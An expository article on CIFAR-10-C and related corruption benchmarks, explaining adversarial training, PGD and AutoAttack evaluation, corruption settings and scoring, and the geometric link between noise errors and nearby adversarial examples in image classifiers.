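# CIFAR-10-C and other corruption benchmarks as tests of adversarially trained image classifiers

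## Average-case and worst-case robustness

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Even if it is very accurate on ordinary test pictures, its accuracy can fall sharply when those pictures are altered. The change may be accidental, such as sensor noise, fog or heavy compression, or an attacker may alter the pixels slightly to cause a mistake. Adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from images altered to fool it, is a fairly effective defence against such attacks. It is less clear whether it also helps with accidental changes. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that degrades a standard set of small photographs in fifteen ways.

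Those photographs are the test images of CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes of equal size: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. This is why the literature often gives the size of a change as a fraction such as 8/255. An image can be thought of as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and any change to the image as a step away from that point.

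Given an image, a neural network computes a score for each of the ten classes and predicts the class with the highest score. Training needs a finer measure of error than whether the prediction is right, so it uses a loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class after the ten scores are converted into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Standard training adjusts the network's parameters step by step to lower the average loss on the training images.

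### Two definitions of robustness

The two kinds of change call for different measures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced CIFAR-10-C, define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

Here x is an image and y its correct label, both drawn from the distribution D of ordinary images. The function c is a corruption, such as a particular strength of blur, drawn from a set C, and f is the classifier. The inner part is the probability that f still gives the right label after the corruption. The E in front averages this probability over corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. The corruptions are chosen without regard to the classifier's weaknesses.

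Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum. In the version now standard, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every allowed change:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for all } \delta\in\Delta\big).$$

The symbol δ is the perturbation, a list of 3,072 small numbers to add to the image, and Δ is the threat model, the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. One δ that produces a wrong label is enough to lose the image. (Hendrycks and Dietterich write the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, that means a single perturbation for all images at once, a milder test than the one most papers run, where the attacker picks a new δ for each image.)

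Average-case accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 100% while worst-case accuracy is zero. Suppose there are a hundred possible changes to each image, and for every image exactly one of them fools the classifier. Its average accuracy is 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. Random testing often misses rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching that failure.

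The threat model must also limit the attacker, who could otherwise replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck. Most work limits the size of δ in one of two ways. The L-infinity threat model caps the largest change to any single value, usually at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or about 3% of the full range. The L2 threat model caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), usually at 0.5. People call both sets "balls" around the image, though the L-infinity ball is a box with 3,072 dimensions. Under both threat models, every value in the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1 so that the image remains valid.

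Neither the L-infinity ball nor the L2 ball contains the other. The L-infinity model permits changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, a change of L2 length √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74, which is more than three times the L2 limit. The L2 model permits changing a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the L-infinity cap. An L2 attacker can therefore make large changes to a few pixels, which an L-infinity attacker cannot do. Because each model permits changes that the other forbids, a classifier trained against one has no guaranteed robustness to the other.

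Croce and colleagues take these radii from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same anywhere inside the ball. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that standard attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors pick out the altered images almost perfectly, and that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's do not generalise well to higher resolutions. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this kind match real threats poorly, but they argue that a classifier that fails inside such a ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, so passing is a necessary first step. That seems right, but the argument is about attackers and does not directly apply to corruptions such as fog.

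### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right].$$

L is the loss and θ denotes the network's parameters. In the inner maximization, the network is fixed and the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer adjusts the parameters so that this worst-case loss is low. If Δ contains only the zero perturbation, the problem reduces to standard training.

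In adversarial training, the program runs an attack on the current network for each batch of images, then updates the parameters as if the attacked images were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem implies that such an update lowers the worst-case loss, provided that the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. They rely instead on experiments in which the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

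The attack they used is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the name comes from descending on the negative of the loss; in effect the attack climbs). For the L-infinity ball, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

The attack starts at a random point inside the ball. It then computes the gradient ∇L, which shows whether a small increase in each of the 3,072 values would raise or lower the loss. Using only the sign of each entry, it moves every value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any value that has left the ball to the nearest permitted value. The attack repeats these steps from the new point.

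Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 using an attack with seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. If a pixel's red value is 100, for example, the attack can move it anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105. If the gradient is positive, the first step raises it to 107. A second step in the same direction would raise it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because the image's other 3,071 values have also moved, the third step lowers it to 106. The L2 attack is similar, but it divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its length exceeds the radius.

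The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a faster, one-step version of PGD. It computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves every value by the full radius, so our red value goes to 92 or 108. This would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear across the ball. The loss is roughly linear close to the image, but not as far out as 8/255. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images at large radii learned to handle that narrow set of images and had no robustness against PGD. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, call this failure by its later name, catastrophic overfitting. They train with one step at small radii, where it works as well as PGD, and with ten steps at 8/255 and above.

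The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same family given standard training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The defence therefore lowers clean accuracy somewhat and still leaves more than half of the images open to attack. Because the network was the same in all three attacked measurements, its apparent robustness fell by ten points only because the attack improved.

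### Measuring the two kinds of robustness

Robust accuracy depends on every perturbation in the ball, and nobody can check them all. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. An attack instead searches for one perturbation that makes the classifier fail. Finding one proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but finding none may mean either that the image is safe or that the search was poor. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack overstates it.

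Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better. This has held up fairly well for their own network, but PGD can fail badly on others. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces the failures to the fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others, and to the cross-entropy loss. If a network is extremely confident, the probability of the correct class is so near 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all ten class scores by a large constant is enough to cause this. PGD then stops finding the network's mistakes, even though the network is just as fragile as before and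 gives the same answers, because the highest score stays highest.

Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its own step size;
- the same search on a different loss, which compares scores as a ratio so that rescaling them makes no difference;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
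- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 published models with deterministic defences and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% for the public version of the Mądry network, and from 31.4% to zero for another CIFAR-10 model. The cross-entropy attack alone would have left the second model with an accuracy of 89.48%.

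AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein, who developed it, offer it as a minimum test. Carlini and colleagues want every defence to face attacks designed specifically against it. As a compromise, RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model, accepts results from stronger external attacks, and excludes some types of model, such as those with random components, that tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. This is probably good enough for comparing many ordinary networks on equal terms.

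The images in a corruption test are fixed before anyone chooses a classifier, so the tester only has to run the network on them and count the correct answers. A more skilled tester couldn't later find a lower accuracy for the same network on the same images. The remaining uncertainty is sampling error. For an accuracy of 80% on 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points.

At most settings, however, the corruptions are larger on average than any change in the two balls. Kireev and colleagues measured the average L2 distance between clean images and their CIFAR-10-C versions for all fifteen corruptions at all five severities. The averages range from 0.43, for the mildest defocus blur, to 12.95, for the strongest brightness change. Only the mildest defocus blur is below the usual L2 radius of 0.5. Sixty-nine of the 75 averages are above 1.74, the largest L2 distance that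 a change inside the L-infinity ball can produce, so at those settings at least some of the images, and probably most, lie outside that ball as well.

Even a network with perfect robust accuracy would therefore have no guarantee on nearly all of the benchmark. It might still do well, because a network that has learned to disregard small worst-case changes may rely on more stable features of the image. For random noise, a geometric argument also links ordinary errors to nearby adversarial examples. But the network might do worse than a standard one, because it gave up clean accuracy for protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Kireev and colleagues reviewed the work up to 2021 and found no consensus on whether protection inside a small ball carries over to large changes that no attacker chose.

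## What CIFAR-10-C contains and what its scores measure

When Hendrycks and Dietterich built their benchmark, many researchers used "robustness" to mean only robustness to attackers. Speech recognition researchers, by contrast, tested their systems mostly on street noise, background chatter and wind, because those problems were always present and unsolved. Hendrycks and Dietterich knew of no comprehensive test of that kind for image classification. Earlier papers had each tried a few types of noise or blur, and had found that training on one corruption did little to help with the others. A fixed public suite would make it harder for researchers to change the evaluation criteria or report only the corruptions on which their own method did well.

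The main suite, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption at five severities each to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. This makes 75 degraded versions of each image. CIFAR-10-C is a small edition for quicker experiments. Hendrycks and Dietterich claimed that a better score should indicate a general gain in robustness because the corruptions are so diverse and numerous. Their claim assumes that the classifier did not train on those corruptions, a practice they discourage, or on close imitations of them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) warn in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions* that gains from training on similar-looking changes may not carry over to other corruptions.

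In an early draft of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) reported that results on corrupted 32 × 32 images, the size used in CIFAR-10-C, do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. An early version of the notes to their code included a milder warning that gains on CIFAR-10-C "may be much less indicative of ImageNet-C improvements". Later versions omit the warning, but it is still a good reason to treat a CIFAR-10-C result as evidence only about small images until someone repeats it on large ones.

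### The corruptions and their settings

*CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), the download page for the data, describes one file per corruption. Each file contains the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at five severities, in order from 1 to 5. The 15 main corruption types thus supply 750,000 test images, made from only 10,000 different photographs. Some corruptions have a random part that varies from image to image, such as the shape of a fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer that researchers use the stored images instead of generating new ones, so that everyone tests on the same random draws.

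YAMLE, a machine-learning library, contains an adapted copy of the code that generates the corruptions, with separate settings for images of 32 pixels or fewer. The copy uses rewritten motion blur code but keeps the general recipe. The settings below are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

The noise group has three corruptions. Gaussian noise, which can appear in low light, adds an independent random number to each of the 3,072 values, with a standard deviation of 0.04 at severity 1 and 0.10 at severity 5. The code then clips the results to between 0 and 1. Shot noise imitates the graininess caused by light arriving in discrete particles. The code multiplies each value by a constant (500 at severity 1, 50 at severity 5), draws a random count from a Poisson distribution with that product as its mean, and divides the count by the constant. Bright areas therefore get more noise than dark ones.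 At severity 5, a fully bright value gets noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14, while a value of zero doesn't change. Impulse noise, which bit errors can cause, replaces 1% of the values at severity 1, and 7% at severity 5, with either 0 or 1.

The four blurs mix each pixel with others:

- Defocus blur takes a weighted average over neighbouring pixels. At severity 1 a pixel keeps about 85% of its own value, so the change is very slight. At severity 5 the code replaces it with the plain average of a 3 × 3 block.
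- Glass blur imitates frosted glass by swapping neighbouring pixels at random, with a little smoothing before and after.
- Motion blur smears the image along a line at a random angle, as when the camera moves quickly.
- Zoom blur averages the image with enlarged copies of itself, up to about 5% larger at severity 1 and about 25% larger at severity 5.

In the weather group, snow whitens the picture and adds random flecks streaked in the direction of fall. Frost lays part of a photograph of ice crystals over the image. Fog adds a cloud pattern, which the diamond-square algorithm generates by filling a grid with random values from coarse to fine. The code then scales the sum back to the original range, which reduces the contrast of the original picture. At severity 5, a picture that contains some pure white keeps only 40% of its contrast under the cloud. Brightness raises the brightness component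 of each pixel's colour by 0.05 at severity 1 and by 0.30 at severity 5.

The first corruption in the digital group, contrast, moves every pixel towards the average colour of the image. Each pixel keeps 75% of its difference from that average at severity 1 and 15% at severity 5, which leaves the picture close to a flat patch of colour. Pixelation shrinks the image to 30 × 30 pixels at severity 1, or 20 × 20 at severity 5, and enlarges it again. JPEG compression saves the image at a quality setting of 80 at severity 1 and 40 at severity 5. An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes parts of the image.

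The five severity levels do not always apply the same distortion with increasing strength. At severity 1, the elastic transformation has no local warping. The code moves three anchor points by up to about 2.6 pixels in each direction, which shifts, stretches or shears the whole picture. By severity 5 these movements are under one pixel, and local warping has been added. The same severity level also differs in strength between CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which uses larger images. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise has standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.38, and the strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C falls between the two mildest of those levels. JPEG quality in ImageNet-C runs from 25 down to 7, and every CIFAR-10-C level uses a higher quality than that. The designers presumably chose gentler settings for CIFAR-10-C because a 32 × 32 picture contains so little detail.

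Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruption types, one for each group, so that researchers can tune their methods without looking at the main 15. Speckle noise adds random noise in proportion to each pixel's brightness. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, giving nearer ones more weight. Spatter imitates rain on the lens at severities 1 to 3 and mud at 4 and 5. Saturation changes the strength of the colours. Severities 1 and 2 cut it to 30% and 10%, which makes the picture almost grey, while severities 3 to 5 increase it. Some researchers average over all 19 types, which gives a different score from averaging over the usual 15.

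### How large the corruptions are

The length of Gaussian noise is easy to work out. If each of the 3,072 values gets an independent random change with standard deviation σ, the squared changes add up to about 3,072σ², so the L2 length of the whole change is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4\,\sigma.$$

At the strongest setting, σ = 0.1, the noise has an L2 length of about 5.54. The length hardly varies between draws (its standard deviation is about 0.07), because the large and small changes balance out over so many values. The noise is thus about eleven times as long as the usual L2 radius of 0.5, and about three times as long as the longest change that fits in the L-infinity ball of 8/255. About three quarters of the individual changes also exceed the 8/255 limit, and even at the mildest setting, σ = 0.04, more than 40% of them do.

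The table shows the average distances Kireev and colleagues measured on the stored images at the mildest and strongest severities, first as L2 distance and then on LPIPS, a perceptual scale.

| Corruption | L2, severity 1 | L2, severity 5 | LPIPS, severity 1 | LPIPS, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 5.34 | 0.027 | 0.359 |
| Shot noise | 1.67 | 5.13 | 0.089 | 0.341 |
| Impulse noise | 3.08 | 8.20 | 0.136 | 0.452 |
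| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 2.98 | 0.003 | 0.153 |
| Glass blur | 4.70 | 6.28 | 0.253 | 0.321 |
| Motion blur | 2.40 | 4.97 | 0.059 | 0.211 |
| Zoom blur | 3.04 | 5.40 | 0.079 | 0.189 |
| Snow | 2.92 | 12.17 | 0.068 | 0.227 |
| Frost | 6.86 | 10.26 | 0.077 | 0.266 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 10.20 | 0.022 | 0.332 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 12.95 | 0.006 | 0.132 |
| Contrast | 2.80 | 9.51 | 0.020 | 0.386 |
| Elastic transformation | 7.37 | 4.76 | 0.168 | 0.198 |
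| Pixelation | 1.25 | 3.04 | 0.130 | 0.202 |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 2.38 | 0.073 | 0.153 |

These measurements agree well with the settings in YAMLE. For Gaussian noise, the formula predicts 2.22 and 5.54, and the measured figures are slightly lower because the code clips values to the permitted range. For contrast, the distance should be proportional to the share of contrast removed, and it doubles from 2.80 when the code removes a quarter to 5.60 when it removes half (severity 2).

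The L2 distance does not always rise with severity. For the elastic transformation it falls at every step, from 7.37 to 4.76, because the code shifts the whole picture less as severity rises, and a shift of two or three pixels changes nearly every value along the picture's edges and textures. The distance for glass blur does not rise steadily either, for a similar reason. From severity 1 to 3 the code swaps pixels once and smooths the result more at each level, so the distance drops slightly, from 4.70 to 4.27. At severity 4 the code starts swapping pixels twice, and the distance jumps to 6.73.

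L2 distance is also a poor guide to how much harm a corruption does. Fog and brightness are both among the largest changes in the table, yet Kireev and colleagues found that fog hurts accuracy far more. They therefore prefer LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares how a trained neural network responds to two images:

$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')^2=\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\lVert\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\rVert_2^2.$$

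φ_l(x) is the list of numbers the network computes from image x at layer l. The weights α_l come from people's judgements about which images look more alike. On this scale, the strongest fog is about two and a half times as far from the clean image as the strongest brightness change, although the fog's L2 distance is smaller.

To compare the two measures, Kireev and colleagues took the five severities of each corruption and correlated the average distance with the error rate of a standard network. LPIPS tracked the errors better than L2 for the blur, weather and digital groups, but not for noise. Some of that success is unsurprising, since LPIPS itself relies on an image-recognition network and may share the classifier's sensitivities. (Two of the LPIPS figures at severity 1 also look as if they have changed places. Pixelation starts at 0.130 and falls to 0.060 at severity 2, while Gaussian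 noise leaps from 0.027 to 0.217. If the two starting values trade places, both series rise smoothly.)

### Three ways to score a classifier

Write $E_{s,c}$ for the share of test images that a classifier gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The simplest score is average accuracy:

$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c,\,s}\left(1-E_{s,c}\right).$$

The sum runs over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, which count equally. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to allow for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others, so on ImageNet-C they divide the errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The result is the mean corruption error, or mCE:

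$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100%. Dividing by AlexNet's error gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. If AlexNet gets 20% of images wrong under one corruption and 80% under another, cutting a classifier's error by ten points lowers the ratio by 50 points for the easier corruption and 12.5 points for the harder one.

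A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it is accurate on everything. The relative mCE tries to isolate the damage from corruption by subtracting the error on clean images first:

$$\text{Relative mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

A network can improve on one score and get worse on the other. ResNet-50 is newer and much more accurate than AlexNet, with a clean error on ImageNet of 23.9% against 43.5%. Its mCE is 76.7%, a clear improvement, but its relative mCE is 105.0%, which means it loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from better accuracy in general. DenseNet-121 does slightly worse than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% error) but better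 on both corruption scores, with an mCE of 73.4% and a relative mCE of 92.8%.

Neither mCE nor relative mCE is well defined on CIFAR-10-C because, as Kireev and colleagues point out, CIFAR-10 has no standard AlexNet, and so no agreed set of errors to divide by. Each research group could train its own baseline, but the choice could change the ranking. Suppose classifier A gets 10% of images wrong under brightness and 42% under noise, while classifier B gets 20% and 30% wrong. B has the better average accuracy. If the baseline's errors are 20% and 80%, A has the better (lower) mCE, at about 51% compared with 69% for B. If the baseline's errors are 40% on both corruptions, B has the better mCE.

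Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline can be used, even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, every denominator is the same, and the mCE equals 100% minus the average accuracy. This makes average accuracy a natural choice for CIFAR-10-C, and Kireev and colleagues report it. An always-wrong baseline does not work for the relative mCE, because its error cannot rise when the images get worse, so the formula would divide by zero.

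Relative mCE can give a perfect score to a useless classifier, whichever baseline is used. A classifier that labels every image "frog" is right on the 10% of CIFAR-10 test images that are frogs, and corruption doesn't change its answers. Its error is 90% on both clean and corrupted images, so every difference in the numerator is zero and its relative mCE is 0. Kireev and colleagues give such a constant classifier as a reason to read the score with care.

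This care is especially necessary for adversarially trained classifiers, which tend to lose some accuracy on clean images. For example, a standard network might classify 95% of clean images and 75% of corrupted ones correctly, while an adversarially trained network gets 85% and 75%. The adversarially trained network would look about twice as robust on a relative score, because its accuracy drops by ten points instead of twenty, but it would be no more reliable on foggy or otherwise corrupted images.

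### What the average leaves out

None of the three scores weights the corruptions by how often they occur in the world. Frosted glass and JPEG compression each count for one fifteenth of the total, though far more photographs are JPEG-compressed than taken through frosted glass. Nobody has a universal set of frequencies to use instead, and a camera on a ship would need different ones from a scanner in an office. A user who knew the right frequencies could reweight the fifteen separate results if the researchers had published them. In their notes, Hendrycks and Dietterich urge readers to look at all fifteen, because some methods help with some corruptions and make others worse.

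Real corruptions also occur in combination. A photograph taken on a foggy evening is likely to be dim, noisy and compressed as well. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention in their introduction that people cope with new combinations of snow, blur and pixelation, but the benchmark applies each corruption alone. (ImageNet-C is a slight exception, because all its images are also lightly compressed JPEGs.) CIFAR-10-C also adds noise after the photograph has been shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. A real lens or sensor would degrade the photograph before it was shrunk, and the shrinking would average much of the noise away.

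The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C don't change an object's pose or background, though the elastic transformation may move the object by a few pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich cover small movements in a separate benchmark, ImageNet-P, which also has a CIFAR-10 edition. It uses short sequences in which the picture gradually slides, rotates, tilts or changes size, and measures how often the classifier's answer changes between frames. When only the scale changed slightly, a ResNet-18 changed its answer from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time. For larger differences, Hendrycks and Dietterich refer researchers to ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that classifiers find hard, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of familiar objects.

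Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C doesn't measure how well a classifier withstands an attacker. An accuracy of 80% means that the classifier mislabels a photograph under 15 of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, on average. An attacker who could choose only the type and severity might therefore still cause an error on every photograph.

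## Why errors in noise imply nearby adversarial examples

A classifier's error rate on Gaussian noise, unlike its error rate on most other corruptions, gives information about its vulnerability to adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples close to ordinary images are to be expected, given how often the same networks misclassify noisy images. The argument is exact for linear classifiers but only approximate for neural networks, and it depends on properties of Gaussian noise that fog, blur and contrast changes lack.

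### The half-space picture

Ford and colleagues start from the error set E, all the points in image space that the classifier mislabels. They assume that corruption never changes an image's correct label. Corruption robustness then depends on how often noisy images fall in E, and adversarial robustness on how close E comes to the clean image. In general, neither determines the other. A large error set may lie far from the image, and a thin spike of errors may come very close to it but contain almost no randomly sampled noisy images. Connecting the two kinds of robustness therefore requires an assumption about the shape of E.

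The simplest shape comes from a linear classifier with two classes. Its decision boundary is flat, so the errors around a correctly classified image fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of the boundary. Let d be the L2 distance from the image to the boundary, and let w be a vector of length 1 that points straight at it. Now add Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to each of the n pixel values. The noisy image crosses the boundary only if the part of the noise that points along w, which is w·η, exceeds d. This part is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so it is itself normal with standard deviation σ, however large n is. The error rate μ is therefore

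$$\mu=\mathbb{P}(w\cdot\eta>d)=1-\Phi(d/\sigma)=\Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The minus sign makes d positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half.

Suppose a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1, the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C. The nearest error is then −σΦ⁻¹(0.01), or about 0.23, from the original image. Nearly all the noisy copies are about σ√n away, where n is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 this distance is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. If the image had only three pixel values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

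The formula for d doesn't contain n, so extra dimensions lengthen the noise without making it more harmful. Almost all the added length runs parallel to the boundary, whereas an attacker can point the whole perturbation along w. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) describe the same effect in real networks in their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*. In a slice of image space along two random directions, the boundary usually appears far from the image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a related result for linear regression on Gaussian data. As the dimension grows, the performance lost by making a model robust to random perturbations vanishes, while the performance lost by making it robust to adversarial ones does not.

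By the formula, a linear classifier has no error within the usual L2 radius of 0.5 only if its error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 is at most Φ(−5), or about three in ten million. CIFAR-10-C provides 10,000 noisy images at that severity, too few for even a perfect score to establish a rate that low.

### How closely neural networks follow the formula

A neural network's decision boundary is curved. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already proved that random noise must be roughly √n times as long as the distance to the boundary to cause errors, if the boundary's curvature is small enough. For fully random noise, their condition requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 5n times its distance from the image, which is over 15,000 times for CIFAR-10. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

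The condition is so strict because slight curvature adds up across many directions. Suppose the boundary bends away from the image with an average curvature of k across the 3,071 directions parallel to it. Noise must then travel about ½ × 3,071 × kσ² further to reach it than to reach a flat boundary. At σ = 0.1 and k = 0.01 (a radius of curvature of 100), the shift is 0.15, which is large compared with the distance of 0.23 in the example above. Measurements are needed to determine whether the formula works for real networks.

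For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies are misclassified, and used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image. If the half-space picture is right, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error should be 2.33 times that σ. On CIFAR-10 they tested the standard and adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, and another network trained on images with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.4. On ImageNet they compared a standard network with one trained on noise, because they knew of no public ImageNet network that adversarial training had made properly robust.

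Most of the results lay close to the predicted line. Adversarial training and noise training both increased the tolerable noise and the distance to the nearest error, with noise training having the larger effect on tolerable noise and adversarial training on distance. The adversarially trained network was furthest from the line. Its errors were further away than predicted from its noise results, as one would expect from a method that trains against the worst direction. The plotted distances are not exact, because PGD can only overstate the distance and the search stopped at a radius of 1.

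Ford and colleagues also drew slices of image space around single images. For one CIFAR-10 image, the network misclassified about 1.7% of noisy samples at σ = 0.05. The formula gives a distance of about 0.11 to the nearest error, and PGD found one at 0.12. The researchers then averaged many of the random errors around this image. Each error was about 2.8 from the clean image, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network still misclassified it. This is what would happen if the errors filled a half-space, because averaging cancels the noise parallel to the boundary and leaves the movement across it that all the errors share.

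The formula was less accurate on an ImageNet photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", from which the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of about 0.25. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.19. An attack that accepted any wrong class found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. For a single image, the formula may give only a rough scale, since the nearest error can belong to a different class from the one seen in the noisy copies.

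More recently, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the direction in which the boundary is closest, then for the closest direction at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, which suggests that errors are neither isolated spikes nor one flat half-space. An isolated spike would have given one short distance followed by a jump. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, a linear classifier with ten classes would run out of such directions after nine, because it has at most nine boundaries around an image.

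Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, especially close to the images. But Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network was the least linear of those they tested, so flatness near an image doesn't guarantee that the formula holds at the much larger distances of the noise.

### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

One part of the argument needs no assumption about the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, applies to an error set of any shape. Take Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around a clean image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that fall in E. Then for any ε ≥ 0, the share of noisy copies within L2 distance ε of an error satisfies

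$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{distance to }E\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\varepsilon/\sigma\big).$$

If μ is below one half, set ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The right-hand side becomes Φ(0), which is one half. At least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within that distance of an error, and the median distance ε* from a noisy copy to its nearest error satisfies

$$\varepsilon^{*}\le-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

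The bound is exact when the error set is a half-space, so among all error sets that contain the same share of noisy images, a half-space keeps noisy images overall as far from errors as possible. For any classifier that misclassifies 1% of an image's noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the copies are within 0.23 of an error.

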